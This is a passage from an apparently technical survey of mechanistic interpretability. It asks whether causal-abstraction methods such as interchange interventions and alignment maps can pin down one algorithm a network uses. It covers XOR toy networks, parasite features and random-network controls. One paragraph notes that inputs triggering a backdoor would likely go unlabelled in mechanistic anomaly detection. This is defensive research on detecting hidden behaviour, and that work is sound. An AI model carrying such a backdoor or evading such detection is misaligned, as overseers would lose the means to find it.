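A labelling method should be able to abstain. The assignment procedure abstains by assigning an input to the trivial model, and a contest abstains when no candidate wins often enough. In the adding task, an input may be assigned to the trivial model, "all at once", because the network had already finished the sum by the chosen layer, used an algorithm that isn't on the list, or followed one of the candidates in a way that the alignment missed. "All at once" passes in each case, so assigning an input to it is not evidence that the network added the three numbers in one step.

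Testing other layers can separate some of these cases. If an input has no label at layer 7 but clearly belongs to X + Y at layer 5, the network had probably just finished the sum. If it has no label at any layer, either the list of candidates or the alignments are inadequate for that input.

Ties are another reason to abstain from choosing a single label. If two candidates pass on an input and no available partner separates them, the input should keep both labels until someone finds a partner that does.

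The unlabelled inputs may matter most for mechanistic anomaly detection. A backdoor is unlikely to be among the candidate models, so the inputs that trigger it would probably go unlabelled, along with ordinary inputs that the alignment handles badly. Lowering the threshold until every input has a label, with no input left assigned to the trivial model, would hide both kinds of input.

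## Can several different algorithms pass the test on one network?

When an input fits two candidate algorithms, the experimenter may need better input pairs, or the network may satisfy both algorithms. It is hard to tell which is true for a language model because researchers test only the few candidates they have thought of, whereas they can test every candidate on a very small network.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this question in tiny networks that they trained on logic gates, which are functions such as "and" and "or" with true-or-false inputs. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics to describe an explanation that is the only one to meet the agreed criteria. They looked at two approaches. A researcher can start from an algorithm and search for the activations that carry its variables, as DAS does, or first find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and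 then work out what its neurons mean. Neither approach reliably led to a unique explanation.

### Counting explanations of XOR

One of the networks Méloux and colleagues studied computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested only two algorithms on it, but found 159 mappings from the algorithms' variables to the network's neurons that pass every interchange intervention and include no superfluous neurons. When they started from circuits instead, they found 85 that compute XOR perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, which gives more than 45,000 explanations for a network with four possible input combinations.

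The median number of mappings grew quickly with network size, from 8 in the smallest networks to about 3,700 in the largest. Networks that had to learn several tasks had fewer mappings, perhaps because fewer of their neurons were interchangeable. Under 2 percent of the networks had only one mapping.

Some of this abundance may come from the task, which has only four inputs and so gives a wrong mapping few chances to fail. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also points out that these circuits are defined differently from the ones researchers look for in transformers. The counts therefore don't measure how many explanations a language model has, but they show that thousands of explanations can all get a perfect score.

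### One network that satisfies two algorithms

A hand-built network shows how this can happen. Here are two algorithms for XOR:

- "At least one, not both": P = x OR y, Q = NOT (x AND y), and the output is P AND Q.
- "Only x or only y": U = x AND NOT y, V = y AND NOT x, and the output is U OR V.

The network has two hidden layers. In layer 1, neuron a copies x, neuron b copies y, and neuron n computes NOT (x AND y). In layer 2, u computes a AND n, while v computes b AND n. The output is u OR v. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its activations are:

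| x, y | a, b, n | u, v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The algorithm "only x or only y" fits layer 2, with U in neuron u and V in neuron v. When the base is 1, 0 and the source is 0, 1, copying U from the source changes it from 1 to 0. V is already 0, so the algorithm predicts an output of 0. The same swap in the network sets u to 0 and leaves v at 0, and the output is 0.

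"At least one, not both" fits layer 1, with P in neurons a and b together and Q in neuron n. With 0, 0 as the base and 1, 1 as the source, copying P changes it from 0 to 1 and leaves Q at 1, so the algorithm predicts 1. In the network, a and b become 1 and n stays at 1. Both u and v then become 1, and so does the output.

Each algorithm passes all 64 combinations of a base input with one source input for each of its two variables. Both pass because (a OR b) AND n always equals (a AND n) OR (b AND n). The network computes the expression on the right, but copying activations in layer 1 can't distinguish it from the expression on the left. Testing more separating pairs would not help, because neither algorithm fails on any combination.

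### The same algorithm in several places

Whether an extra explanation affects the mechanism label depends on how it differs from the others. If DAS finds X + Y in two different subspaces of the adding network, the label "X and Y first" fits both, and only the location of the sum differs.

Researchers often treat structural differences between circuits as evidence of different mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this inference on five language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C the right answer is D. The researchers kept the task the same but varied how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control sample. They extracted three circuits per model and condition, 75 in all.

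Connections found only in the circuits for one band also improved performance on the other bands, although the circuits looked specialised and those for rare tokens were larger. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between bands also worked. Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits, so much of the variety came from the search.

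A test that finds no difference may be too insensitive to detect one. To check for this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and to recall a memorised answer under another. Their methods found circuits in these transformers that differed in both function and structure. In the Pythia models, the same methods could have missed a difference in accuracy smaller than about one to three percentage points, or a specialisation inside a single component.

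Chen and colleagues deliberately searched GPT-2 for different circuits that could complete a sentence about Mary and John, adding a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each circuit still chose the right name every time when every other connection was set to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid realisations and should not count as *the* mechanism for a task. However, removing 96 percent of a network's connections takes it far from its normal state, so the result shows that either circuit can do the task alone, but not how much each contributes when the whole model runs.

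Separate sets of neurons can also produce the same change in a model's answer. One riddle in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* has the answer "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*. Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the film's main character makes the model answer "Simba". The study ran riddles of this kind on three models and tested every subset of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model only weakly preferred the right answer, although the cutoff for "weak" was set after some of the results were known. Copying in activations from unrelated riddles also weakened the right answer considerably, so some subsets may have changed the answer more by disrupting "Scar" than by supplying "Simba".

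*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reran a circuit analysis while varying seven defensible choices of method, and found circuits that were not interchangeable in function. Giving two circuits the same label therefore requires testing whether they are interchangeable, for example by running each circuit on the inputs that produced the other.

### A coarser and a finer version

Two passing algorithms can also differ only in how much they specify. In the XOR network, an algorithm that keeps U as a variable and computes everything else in one step also passes. "Only x or only y" describes U the same way and also describes V, so if this more detailed algorithm is right, the less detailed one is too.

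The sensible label is the most detailed one that passes. Choosing the highest-scoring label instead tends to favour less detailed ones, because they can fail in fewer ways. For Alpaca, the candidate with only the lower price boundary scored slightly higher than the one with both, but that is no reason to drop the upper boundary from the label.

### Algorithms that contradict each other

"At least one, not both" and "Only x or only y" are different algorithms. Each has a variable that the other lacks, so neither can be obtained from the other by leaving something out. The two labels conflict if the question is simply which algorithm the network used on the input 1, 1.

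The conflict disappears if the labels include a location. On the input 1, 1, the activations in layer 1 correspond to "at least one" and "not both", and those in layer 2 correspond to "only x" and "only y". Both statements are true of the same run. But the network then has no single algorithm, so anyone comparing the labels of two inputs has to do so at the same layer.

Naming the layer does not always show which algorithm the network uses. If a layer still holds X, Y and Z separately, both orders of addition can pass there, and the experimenter should look at later layers. The unrestricted alignment maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* are a more serious problem because they let incompatible algorithms pass at the same place.

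### Two inputs that always agree

*A Small Foundational Puzzle for Causal Theories of Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a model in which an inner variable X₃ copies X₁, and the output X₅ copies X₃. The output therefore depends on X₁ and not on X₂, but the only permitted inputs are 0, 0 and 1, 1. Neither specifying a location nor improving the search can settle this case.

The candidate algorithm is a chain in which Y₁ determines Y₂ and Y₂ determines the output Y₃. Suppose a researcher correctly aligns Y₂ with X₃ and Y₃ with X₅, but wrongly aligns Y₁ with X₂. On the input 0, 0, setting Y₂ to 1 makes the algorithm output 1, and setting X₃ to 1 makes the model output 1. Y₁ and X₂ both stay at 0. Every other permitted test also succeeds, so the researcher would conclude that X₂ causes the output. But on the input 1, 0, this algorithm would output 0, while the model returns 1.

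One commenter replied that an explanation should state the conditions under which it holds, in this case that X₁ equals X₂. The post's author agreed that stating this condition would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the explanation good. Another commenter showed that any abstraction that holds on a finite set of inputs can fail on some additional input, depending on what the underlying model does there. The author found this unsurprising. Their complaint was that the abstraction misdescribes the computation even on the two inputs it covers.

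The permitted inputs contain no separating pair for "reads X₁" and "reads X₂". If the experimenter can run the model on 1, 0, one run distinguishes them. If the two inputs always agree for a good reason, the experimenter can still overwrite one of them inside the network, but the model may then behave in ways it never does on real inputs. Without either test, the label should be "reads X₁ or X₂".

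### Is it enough to predict and control?

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic response that an explanation only has to predict what the network does and let people manipulate it. By this standard, having several explanations is harmless. An engineer who wants to change the XOR network's output can do so with either algorithm.

This is reasonable for engineering, but identifying a mechanism requires ruling out rival algorithms as well. The puzzle also shows that an explanation can predict perfectly on the permitted inputs and fail on an input outside that set.

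Another response is to make the test stricter. Strong abstraction, which covers every intervention on the algorithm, doesn't distinguish between the XOR algorithms, since one can set P and Q, or U and V, to any combination of values. It can also reject useful models, as *Abstracting Causal Models* points out. Some high-level variables, such as a total and its parts, depend on each other logically, so certain combinations of their values are meaningless. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) proposes a different standard, under which true predictions about interventions should stay true when one model is transformed into another. It argues that existing definitions of abstraction don't always meet this standard, and that researchers must first say which real actions count as which interventions.

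Copying smaller parts of a variable's group is a stricter test that does separate the XOR algorithms. Suppose the base is 0, 0 and we copy only neuron b. The output becomes 1 when the source is 0, 1 but stays at 0 when the source is 1, 0. Both sources have the same value of P, so b carries y rather than "at least one". A rule that no part of a group may carry information the variable lacks would leave only "Only x or only y". But this rule would also reject the pair of neurons that stores "the first pair matches" in the earlier matching network, because each of those neurons responds to only one kind of mismatch.

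### Choosing the simplest explanation

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits. This rules out explanations with useless steps, but many explanations can be equally simple. Both XOR algorithms have two inner variables and one operation that combines them, and all 159 mappings were already minimal.

Simplicity also depends on which steps count as basic. If XOR itself is a basic step, the simplest explanation is that the network computes XOR, without describing how it does so. In the adding task, preferring fewer steps would likewise favour "All at once", the trivial model.

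Shrinking a circuit doesn't necessarily isolate indispensable connections, either. Chen and colleagues reduced a circuit for the Mary-and-John task to three connections. They then excluded each of the three in turn and still found good circuits without it.

### Stating the assumptions

Researchers in statistics and economics accept that data alone rarely pick out one causal explanation, so they state the assumptions needed to single one out. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should do the same. They distinguish validation, which shows what changed after an intervention, from identification, which explains why that change points to one mechanism rather than another. Under this distinction, a high interchange intervention accuracy is validation, not identification.

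The assumptions they list for activation patching include that the patched parts account for all the causal routes, that patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the chosen score reflects the causal property of interest. Those for causal abstraction include that the search has found a real alignment and not a statistical accident. They ask researchers to name such assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

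Lin and Liu checked ten interpretability papers for a section on identification assumptions and found none, although six papers discussed the subject in part. They hand-picked the papers and only one person coded them, so the numbers are only an illustration. A follow-up with 30 papers used two coders, but they worked from titles, abstracts and other basic information, where a full list of assumptions would seldom appear.

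The label "X and Y first" for the input 2, 3, 4 depends on at least three assumptions: that the right procedure is among the candidates, that the test inputs include pairs that distinguish it from the others, and that the alignment map is of a suitable kind. The experimenter can easily test the first two by adding a candidate such as X + Z, or drawing new partner inputs, and checking whether the label changes.

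### When two interpretations count as one

Some apparent disagreements are only differences in wording. For example, an algorithm that stores "both" and one that stores "not both" can each describe the neuron n, with the values swapped. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) offers a general rule for such cases, that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

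By this rule the XOR algorithms are not equivalent, so their labels can't be merged just because our network satisfies both. A smaller network could have only two hidden neurons, which compute x − y and y − x and replace negative results with zero. These neurons match U and V exactly, so "Only x or only y" passes. But both are zero on inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1, so they can't store "at least one", which is false on the first input and true on the second.

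No one can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva use an approximation to compare two models without interpreting either. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants or to those of the other model, where "close" means that one set can be turned into the other by a linear map. The score, called congruity, is

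1 − |s/n − 1|,

where s is the number of times, out of 2n comparisons, that a model is at least as close to its own variant. If this happens half the time, the score is 1 and the representations give no reason to tell the models apart. If it happens every time, the score is 0.

One test of the score used 600 small transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They implemented six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. Models with the same procedure had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting procedures, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the Mary-and-John task, where earlier studies had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families and 0.13 between them.

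This is a promising way to merge labels that differ only in form, but it compares whole models or large groups of outputs. Sun and Toneva found that GPT-2's predictions of closing brackets and sentence-final punctuation were more similar to its identification of parts of speech than its predictions in general were. A similar comparison could test whether two groups of inputs need different labels, but it would not label an input that belongs to neither group.

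### Where candidate algorithms come from

Researchers usually draw the list of candidates from their own ideas of how to do the task. Sun and Toneva call this step "highly ad hoc", and for complex tasks it is often unclear what a plausible candidate would look like. Working upwards from a circuit avoids the list, but somebody still has to interpret the circuit's parts, usually by hand. Failed interventions can help to repair an existing candidate, as when Li and colleagues discovered a missing variable in their logic task.

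In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn a candidate algorithm from the low-level system itself. They point out that anyone who can add can propose an algorithm for addition, but nobody knows what to propose for a network that predicts how proteins fold.

Their method assumes that many low-level variables share the same causes and effects because they act through a small number of hidden factors. If A is the table that records which of n variables directly influences which, then

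A = Q ◇ Rᵀ,

where Q records which variables feed each factor and R records which variables each factor feeds. The symbol ◇ means that one variable influences another if at least one factor connects them. The factors and their connections form a smaller causal model. Saulus and colleagues prove that this model is a causal abstraction of the original one, in the sense of a uniform transformation.

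Several sets of factors may fit the same table. To exclude the alternatives, a researcher can assume that each factor has "anchors", meaning at least one variable that feeds only this factor and at least one that only this factor feeds. The researcher doesn't need to know which variables these are. Under this and some further assumptions, the factors are unique except for trivial changes such as renaming them.

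In the hand-built XOR network, this assumption would favour "Only x or only y". Neurons a and n feed u, so they form a factor with anchors a and u. Neurons b and n form another, with anchors b and v. A factor for "at least one" would take in a and b and pass its value to both u and v, but a has no connection to v. The choice depends on the wiring, which interchange interventions in layer 1 do not reveal.

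It is unclear whether trained language models have this tidy structure. Saulus and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with a known answer. They also examined what it learned from a network that does arithmetic, but could judge that result only qualitatively. For now, the method is better seen as a source of candidates to test than as a replacement for the test.

### Recomputing the labels under every alignment that passes

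Since several explanations can pass, a useful check is to find out how much the labels depend on which one the experimenter happened to find. The experimenter collects all the alignments that reach the chosen threshold on new pairs, for every candidate, and labels each input again under each of them. The result to report is the share of inputs whose label never changes,

(1/n) · Σ_x 1{ all passing alignments give x the same label }.

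Suppose three alignments each label 900 of the 1,000 inputs in the adding task "X and Y first" and the other 100 "Y and Z first". If the 100 exceptions are the same inputs each time, the three alignments agree on 100 percent of the inputs. If no input is an exception twice, they disagree on 300 inputs and agree on 70 percent, although each alignment gives the same totals.

Before counting, the experimenter should merge labels that differ only in wording, and treat a coarser and a finer label as agreeing on what they have in common. The experimenter should also compare labels only within the same layer. In the hand-built XOR network, the share of labels that agree is 100 percent within each layer but zero across layers. Unlabeled inputs should be counted separately, because otherwise an alignment that labels almost nothing would look stable. Reporting how many inputs have each label also helps,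 because a method that gives every input the same label scores 100 percent.

*Explanation Multiplicity* is a precedent for this kind of check. It follows a proposal from statistics to report a result across all defensible ways of processing the data instead of just one. For mechanism labels, the choices to vary include the layer, the subspace size, the random starting point of DAS and the threshold.

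In a large model, nobody can find every alignment that passes. Finding another one can lower the share of inputs that keep their label but can't raise it, so the reported share is an upper limit. The share also depends on which alignment maps the experimenter allows. If the maps were flexible enough to let every candidate pass, no input would keep its label.

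## How flexible may the map from activations to variables be?

An experimenter looking for X + Y in a network first has to decide what may count as a part of its activations, which could be a set of neurons, a subspace or something more complicated. The experimenter decides this by choosing an alignment map, an invertible function that they apply to the activations before picking out the part for each variable. A more flexible map can find variables that a simpler one misses, but it also lets more wrong candidates pass.

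### Three families of alignment map

An interchange intervention works the same way under any alignment map φ (phi) as under a rotation. The experimenter applies φ to the base and source activations, h_b and h_s, copies P's coordinates from the source to the base, and applies the inverse of φ to the result.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* compares three families of maps and matches each with a hypothesis about how networks store information.

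| Alignment map | What can carry a variable | Hypothesis about storage |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: φ(h) = h | A set of neurons | Privileged bases: individual neurons have a special status |
| Linear: φ(h) = Wh | A linear subspace | Linear representation: information lies in linear subspaces |
| Non-linear: φ is an invertible network | Almost any feature of the activations | Non-linear representation: information may take any form |

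The linear maps in its experiments are rotations, possibly combined with a reflection. DAS uses maps of this kind.

Suppose two activations are the coordinates of a point whose distance from the origin is P and whose angle encodes something else. No rotation can isolate P, because no fixed direction carries it. If φ instead converts the two activations to a radius and an angle, the experimenter can replace the radius and leave the angle unchanged.

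For its non-linear maps, the paper trains reversible residual networks, or RevNets. Each layer of a RevNet splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = a + F(b) and b′ = b + G(a′),

where F and G are small neural networks. However complicated F and G are, subtraction undoes the layer: first b = b′ − G(a′), then a = a′ − F(b). Adding layers, or enlarging F and G, makes the map more flexible.

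### The theorem

The paper's main theorem covers maps with no limit on their complexity. It makes five assumptions:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations makes that output the network's clear first choice.
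4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task passes every interchange intervention on the network, given the right alignment map. The paper also proves that a transformer with random real-valued weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1. It found no two inputs with the same activations among 1.28 million samples in a small trained network. The third assumption can fail in language models because some tokens may be unreachable, but earlier research suggests that this is rare.

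The adding network shows how the proof works. Since no two inputs share a state, φ can give each input a code, such as 123 for the input 1, 2, 3 and 469 for 4, 6, 9 (with 0 standing for 10). It can write the whole code into every coordinate, because a single real number can hold any amount of information. If 1, 2, 3 is the base and 4, 6, 9 is the source, then after the swap P's coordinate contains 469 and the others contain 123. Together they identify both inputs, which is enough to work out what any algorithm predicts for this pair.

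No ordinary run produces such a mixture of codes, so we can choose which activations the inverse of φ turns it into. If we choose activations that make the network answer 13, "X and Y first" passes, and if we choose ones that make it answer 16, "Y and Z first" passes. The third assumption ensures that suitable activations exist. There are also more of them than there are mixtures, so each mixture can have its own and φ stays invertible. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

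In this construction, the map amounts to a table with 999,000 entries, one for each pair of a base and a different source, and the network only outputs the answer from the table. The fifth assumption is needed for the other 1,000 pairs, in which an input is its own source and the swap changes nothing.

### Any input can get any label

Suppose we toss a coin for each of the 1,000 inputs and label it "X and Y first" for heads and "Y and Z first" for tails. We can write an algorithm that adds the numbers in the order given by each label. Its variable P stores the sum of the first two numbers and records which two they were, and its output adds the third. This algorithm returns the correct sum on every input, so by the theorem some alignment map lets it pass all million interventions. If we toss the coins again and get different labels, the algorithm that uses those labels can also pass every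 intervention.

The precautions from earlier sections (using only separating pairs, demanding an IIA of 100 percent and testing each input in both roles) don't rule out the coin-toss labels, because no test ever fails. With unrestricted maps, a mechanism label reflects only the experimenter's choice of map.

### What trained maps can do

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it or that it will work on new examples. The paper therefore trained RevNets of limited size and measured their IIA on held-out data.

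Its first experiments repeat those in which Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a three-layer network for the matching task. With linear maps, the IIA of the algorithm that checks both pairs dropped substantially in the third layer. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was close to 100 percent in every layer, so the drop may reflect the limits of linear maps rather than where the network keeps its intermediate results. Even on networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached more than 80 percent, where chance is about 50.

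One candidate, the algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object, stayed near 50 percent IIA with all three kinds of map. A RevNet could fit it to 1,000 training examples with an IIA above 99 percent, but with 1.28 million examples it did not get past 55 percent, even on the training data. The paper attributes this to the RevNet's limited capacity. By the third layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both comparisons were about 45 times closer together than the closest inputs that did not, so a map has to pick up tiny differences to tell the agreeing inputs apart. This is arguably a good reason to reject the candidate, because the network has almost entirely discarded the object's identity. The result also shows that a non-linear map with limited capacity can still rule out a candidate.

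The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences from the Mary-and-John task, such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. The algorithm answers B in the first case and A in the second.

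Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes, and the alignment was perfect when the models had random weights. The two small models aligned less well after training than before it, possibly because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer RevNet achieved near-perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

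These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Judging by the proof sketch, this assumption matters little because the network's own answers constrain the map only when the swap changes nothing, as when an input is paired with itself, and random draws rarely produce such pairs.

In repeats of the experiment with five other training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the paper's non-linear map failed on one model that had learned the task, probably because the map was poorly trained. A low score from a flexible map is therefore weak evidence that a model does not implement the algorithm being tested.

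### Are the variables in language models linear?

An obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps. This gave more sensible results in the Pythia experiments, where the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* grants that the linear hypothesis looks attractive in this case, but says it can't support that intuition with an argument. The linear map's IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the map itself may have learned part of the task.

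With this restriction, researchers could miss important variables if networks store them non-linearly, and there is some evidence that they do. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in non-linear "onion" representations. They also mention a model trained on games of Othello. One study found a non-linear representation of the board in this model, but later work showed that a linear one fits if each square is labelled as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. Whether a representation is linear can thus depend on which variable one looks for.

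It is less clear whether language models require non-linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites evidence that models represent days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and a study in which non-linear probes recovered sentence structure better than linear ones. However, a circle lies in a plane and a helix fits in a subspace of a few dimensions, so a linear map can still copy the whole variable given enough dimensions. The result on sentence structure comes only from probes, not interventions. As of August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. That is a reason to start with linear maps, though the lack of examples may be partly because most researchers search with linear tools.

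### What linear maps still let through

A linear map can also compute part of the algorithm. Both orders of addition can pass, as before, in a layer that still stores X, Y and Z along three separate directions. If later layers add the three numbers, then after a rotation, copying a single dimension is enough. For the base 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 6, 9, we copy only the coordinate along the direction halfway between X and Y. This raises X + Y from 3 to 10 and splits the increase of 7 equally between the two numbers. The stored values become 4.5, 5.5 and 3, and the network outputs 13.

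"Y and Z first" passes in the same way, along the direction halfway between Y and Z. The earlier follow-up test, which copied smaller parts of S, cannot be applied here because one dimension has no smaller parts. The 4.5 is a warning sign because X is always a whole number in ordinary runs.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can also connect unrelated things. Their first example is a made-up rule that the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but a model may well have one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that affects the verb's number. A map that links the two produces what they call a parasite feature.

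Suppose the coordinate g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the model writes "are" whenever another coordinate, n, is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −0.5 for each. We copy the coordinate along the diagonal between g and n from the woman's sentence into the man's. This splits the difference of 2 in g equally between the two coordinates, so g rises from −1 to 0 and n from −0.5 to 0.5. The model now writes "are", as the made-up rule predicts.

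If n started at −3, no rotation would be enough, because in this example a rotation can raise n by at most 1. Other linear maps have no such limit. Copying one coordinate under an invertible linear map changes the base activations to

h_b + w · (r · (h_s − h_b)),

where r is the direction along which the map measures the difference between the inputs, and w is the direction in which it changes the activations. A rotation requires w and r to be the same. A general linear map requires only that r · w = 1, so it can measure gender along g and push n as far as necessary.

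Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs, another controls the output, and the separation is large enough compared with the spread within each group. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

The experiments allowed only slightly more freedom than DAS does, adding a linear map on two dimensions after the rotation. Interventions using this map made a one-billion-parameter Pythia model follow the gender rule on held-out sentences, and the effect was stronger than with rotations alone.

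Nobody would seriously propose that rule. The second experiment is more worrying because it tested for a variable that the MIB benchmark treats as plausible, the carry in two-digit addition. Copying the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but a search using the slightly freer map found one with high accuracy on held-out sums.

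Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions from the model's activations. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12 percent on average, with a spread of 0.13. The drop is larger than that spread, but far smaller than it would be if the model needed the two dimensions for its carries. The researchers acknowledge that another part of the model might have compensated, so the test is not conclusive on its own. They also found that the same map family could use the carry to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which a carry should not do.

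Plotting the two dimensions gives further evidence. For the real rule that a singular subject takes a singular verb, each input already lay in the region that produces its own answer. For the parasite features, one diagonal separated the inputs and the other separated the outputs, and all the inputs lay in a region where the answer didn't change. An experimenter can check any alignment with a few dimensions this way.

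### Testing the map on new inputs

A lookup table fails on inputs it doesn't contain, so another reply is to demand that the map generalise. In the Pythia experiments described above, the training and test sentences were different but used the same names. When *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tested with entirely different names, the alignment with the random 410-million-parameter model failed. With the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map scored reasonably well.

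This is the clearest separation between trained and random networks in the paper, and holding out sentences alone did not reveal it.

Testing a map on new inputs rules out maps that memorise, but the map may still be computing the variable itself. In the layer that stores X, Y and Z separately, a rotation found with numbers up to 5 would work just as well for numbers up to 10, because the formula for the halfway direction doesn't depend on the numbers. The parasite features also passed on held-out data. Generalisation to deliberately different inputs is necessary for a mechanism label, but not enough.

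### Comparing the score with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability has similar problems. In a small demonstration, the activations of a randomly initialised BERT correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative, and a probe on them performed better than chance.

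The proposed remedy is to run the same method on the trained network and on networks with the same architecture but random weights, and to accept the finding only if the trained network does clearly better. To test an alignment, one could train the same kind of map, with the same amount of data, on each of 19 random networks. If there were no real difference between the trained network and the random ones, the chance that its IIA would be higher than all 19 is 1 in 20.

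The earlier results look weaker when compared with a random network instead of with chance. In the matching task, an IIA of 100 percent is 50 points above chance, but less than 20 points above the best score for a random network. In the Pythia task with an eight-layer RevNet, a random network scores about as high as the trained one, so a perfect score is not evidence that the trained model uses the hypothesized mechanism.

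The paper suggests other comparisons besides random weights: reinitialising a single block of the network, applying a random rotation to its activations, or using a partly trained version. For example, a version of Pythia from before step 3,000 would show whether an alignment appears before the model can do the task.

The paper calls the correction of such artefacts "a low bar", and it is a very low one for mechanism labels. Outperforming a random network shows that training made a difference, but a trained network that stores X, Y and Z separately could outperform random networks on both orders of addition. A parasite feature would probably pass this test too, since a random network has no direction that reliably controls verbs. Justifying a label also requires comparing rival algorithms on the same network, with the same family of maps.

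### The older debate about probes

Researchers who use probes had much the same argument a few years earlier about how powerful a probe should be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes several responses and concludes that none of them settled the question.

One response was to penalise complexity, either by plotting a probe's accuracy against its complexity or by measuring how many bits it takes to describe the probe and its errors. Applied to alignment maps, this would count heavily against the coin-toss labels, because a map that fits them needs a separate entry for almost every pair. It is less useful in closer cases. If a linear map gives one algorithm an IIA of 85 percent and a two-layer RevNet gives another 97 percent, nobody knows how many points to deduct for the extra complexity. Plotting accuracy against complexity can still be informative. As the 410-million-parameter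 Pythia model learned its task, one- and two-layer RevNets came to achieve what had previously required eight layers.

Another response was the control task, in which the experimenter trains the same probe to predict arbitrary labels and checks how well it does. Other researchers have already applied this idea to causal abstraction. In the adding task, the coin-toss algorithm would be a natural control. If a family of maps fits it about as well as "X and Y first" on held-out pairs, the family is too flexible to support any label.

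None of these checks identifies the right family of maps, so a label should name the family that the experimenter used. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues more generally that a set of interventions can only narrow the possible explanations to those that predict the same results for all of those interventions. Its analogy is a pair of iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. The label for 1, 2, 3 would then be "X and Y first, in layer 7, under rotations", and a researcher who allows other maps would have to test the claim again.

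## Can an intervention switch on a mechanism that was not running?

A mechanism label describes how the network handled an input in an ordinary run, but the evidence for it comes from runs with interventions. An intervention can create activations that no real input produces, like the 4.5 stored for X in the last section, and these may set off computations that never happen on real inputs. The output can then match a candidate's prediction even though the network normally gets its answer in another way.

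Sound interventions create unusual states too. If a layer stores X, Y and their sum, setting the sum to 9 on the input 2, 3, 4 leaves X at 2 and Y at 3, a combination that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius r, with coordinates measured from its centre. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough pairs of states, the same happens for almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

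### A pathway that is normally silent

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show with a tiny network how an unnatural state can mislead. For an input x, its three hidden units and its output are

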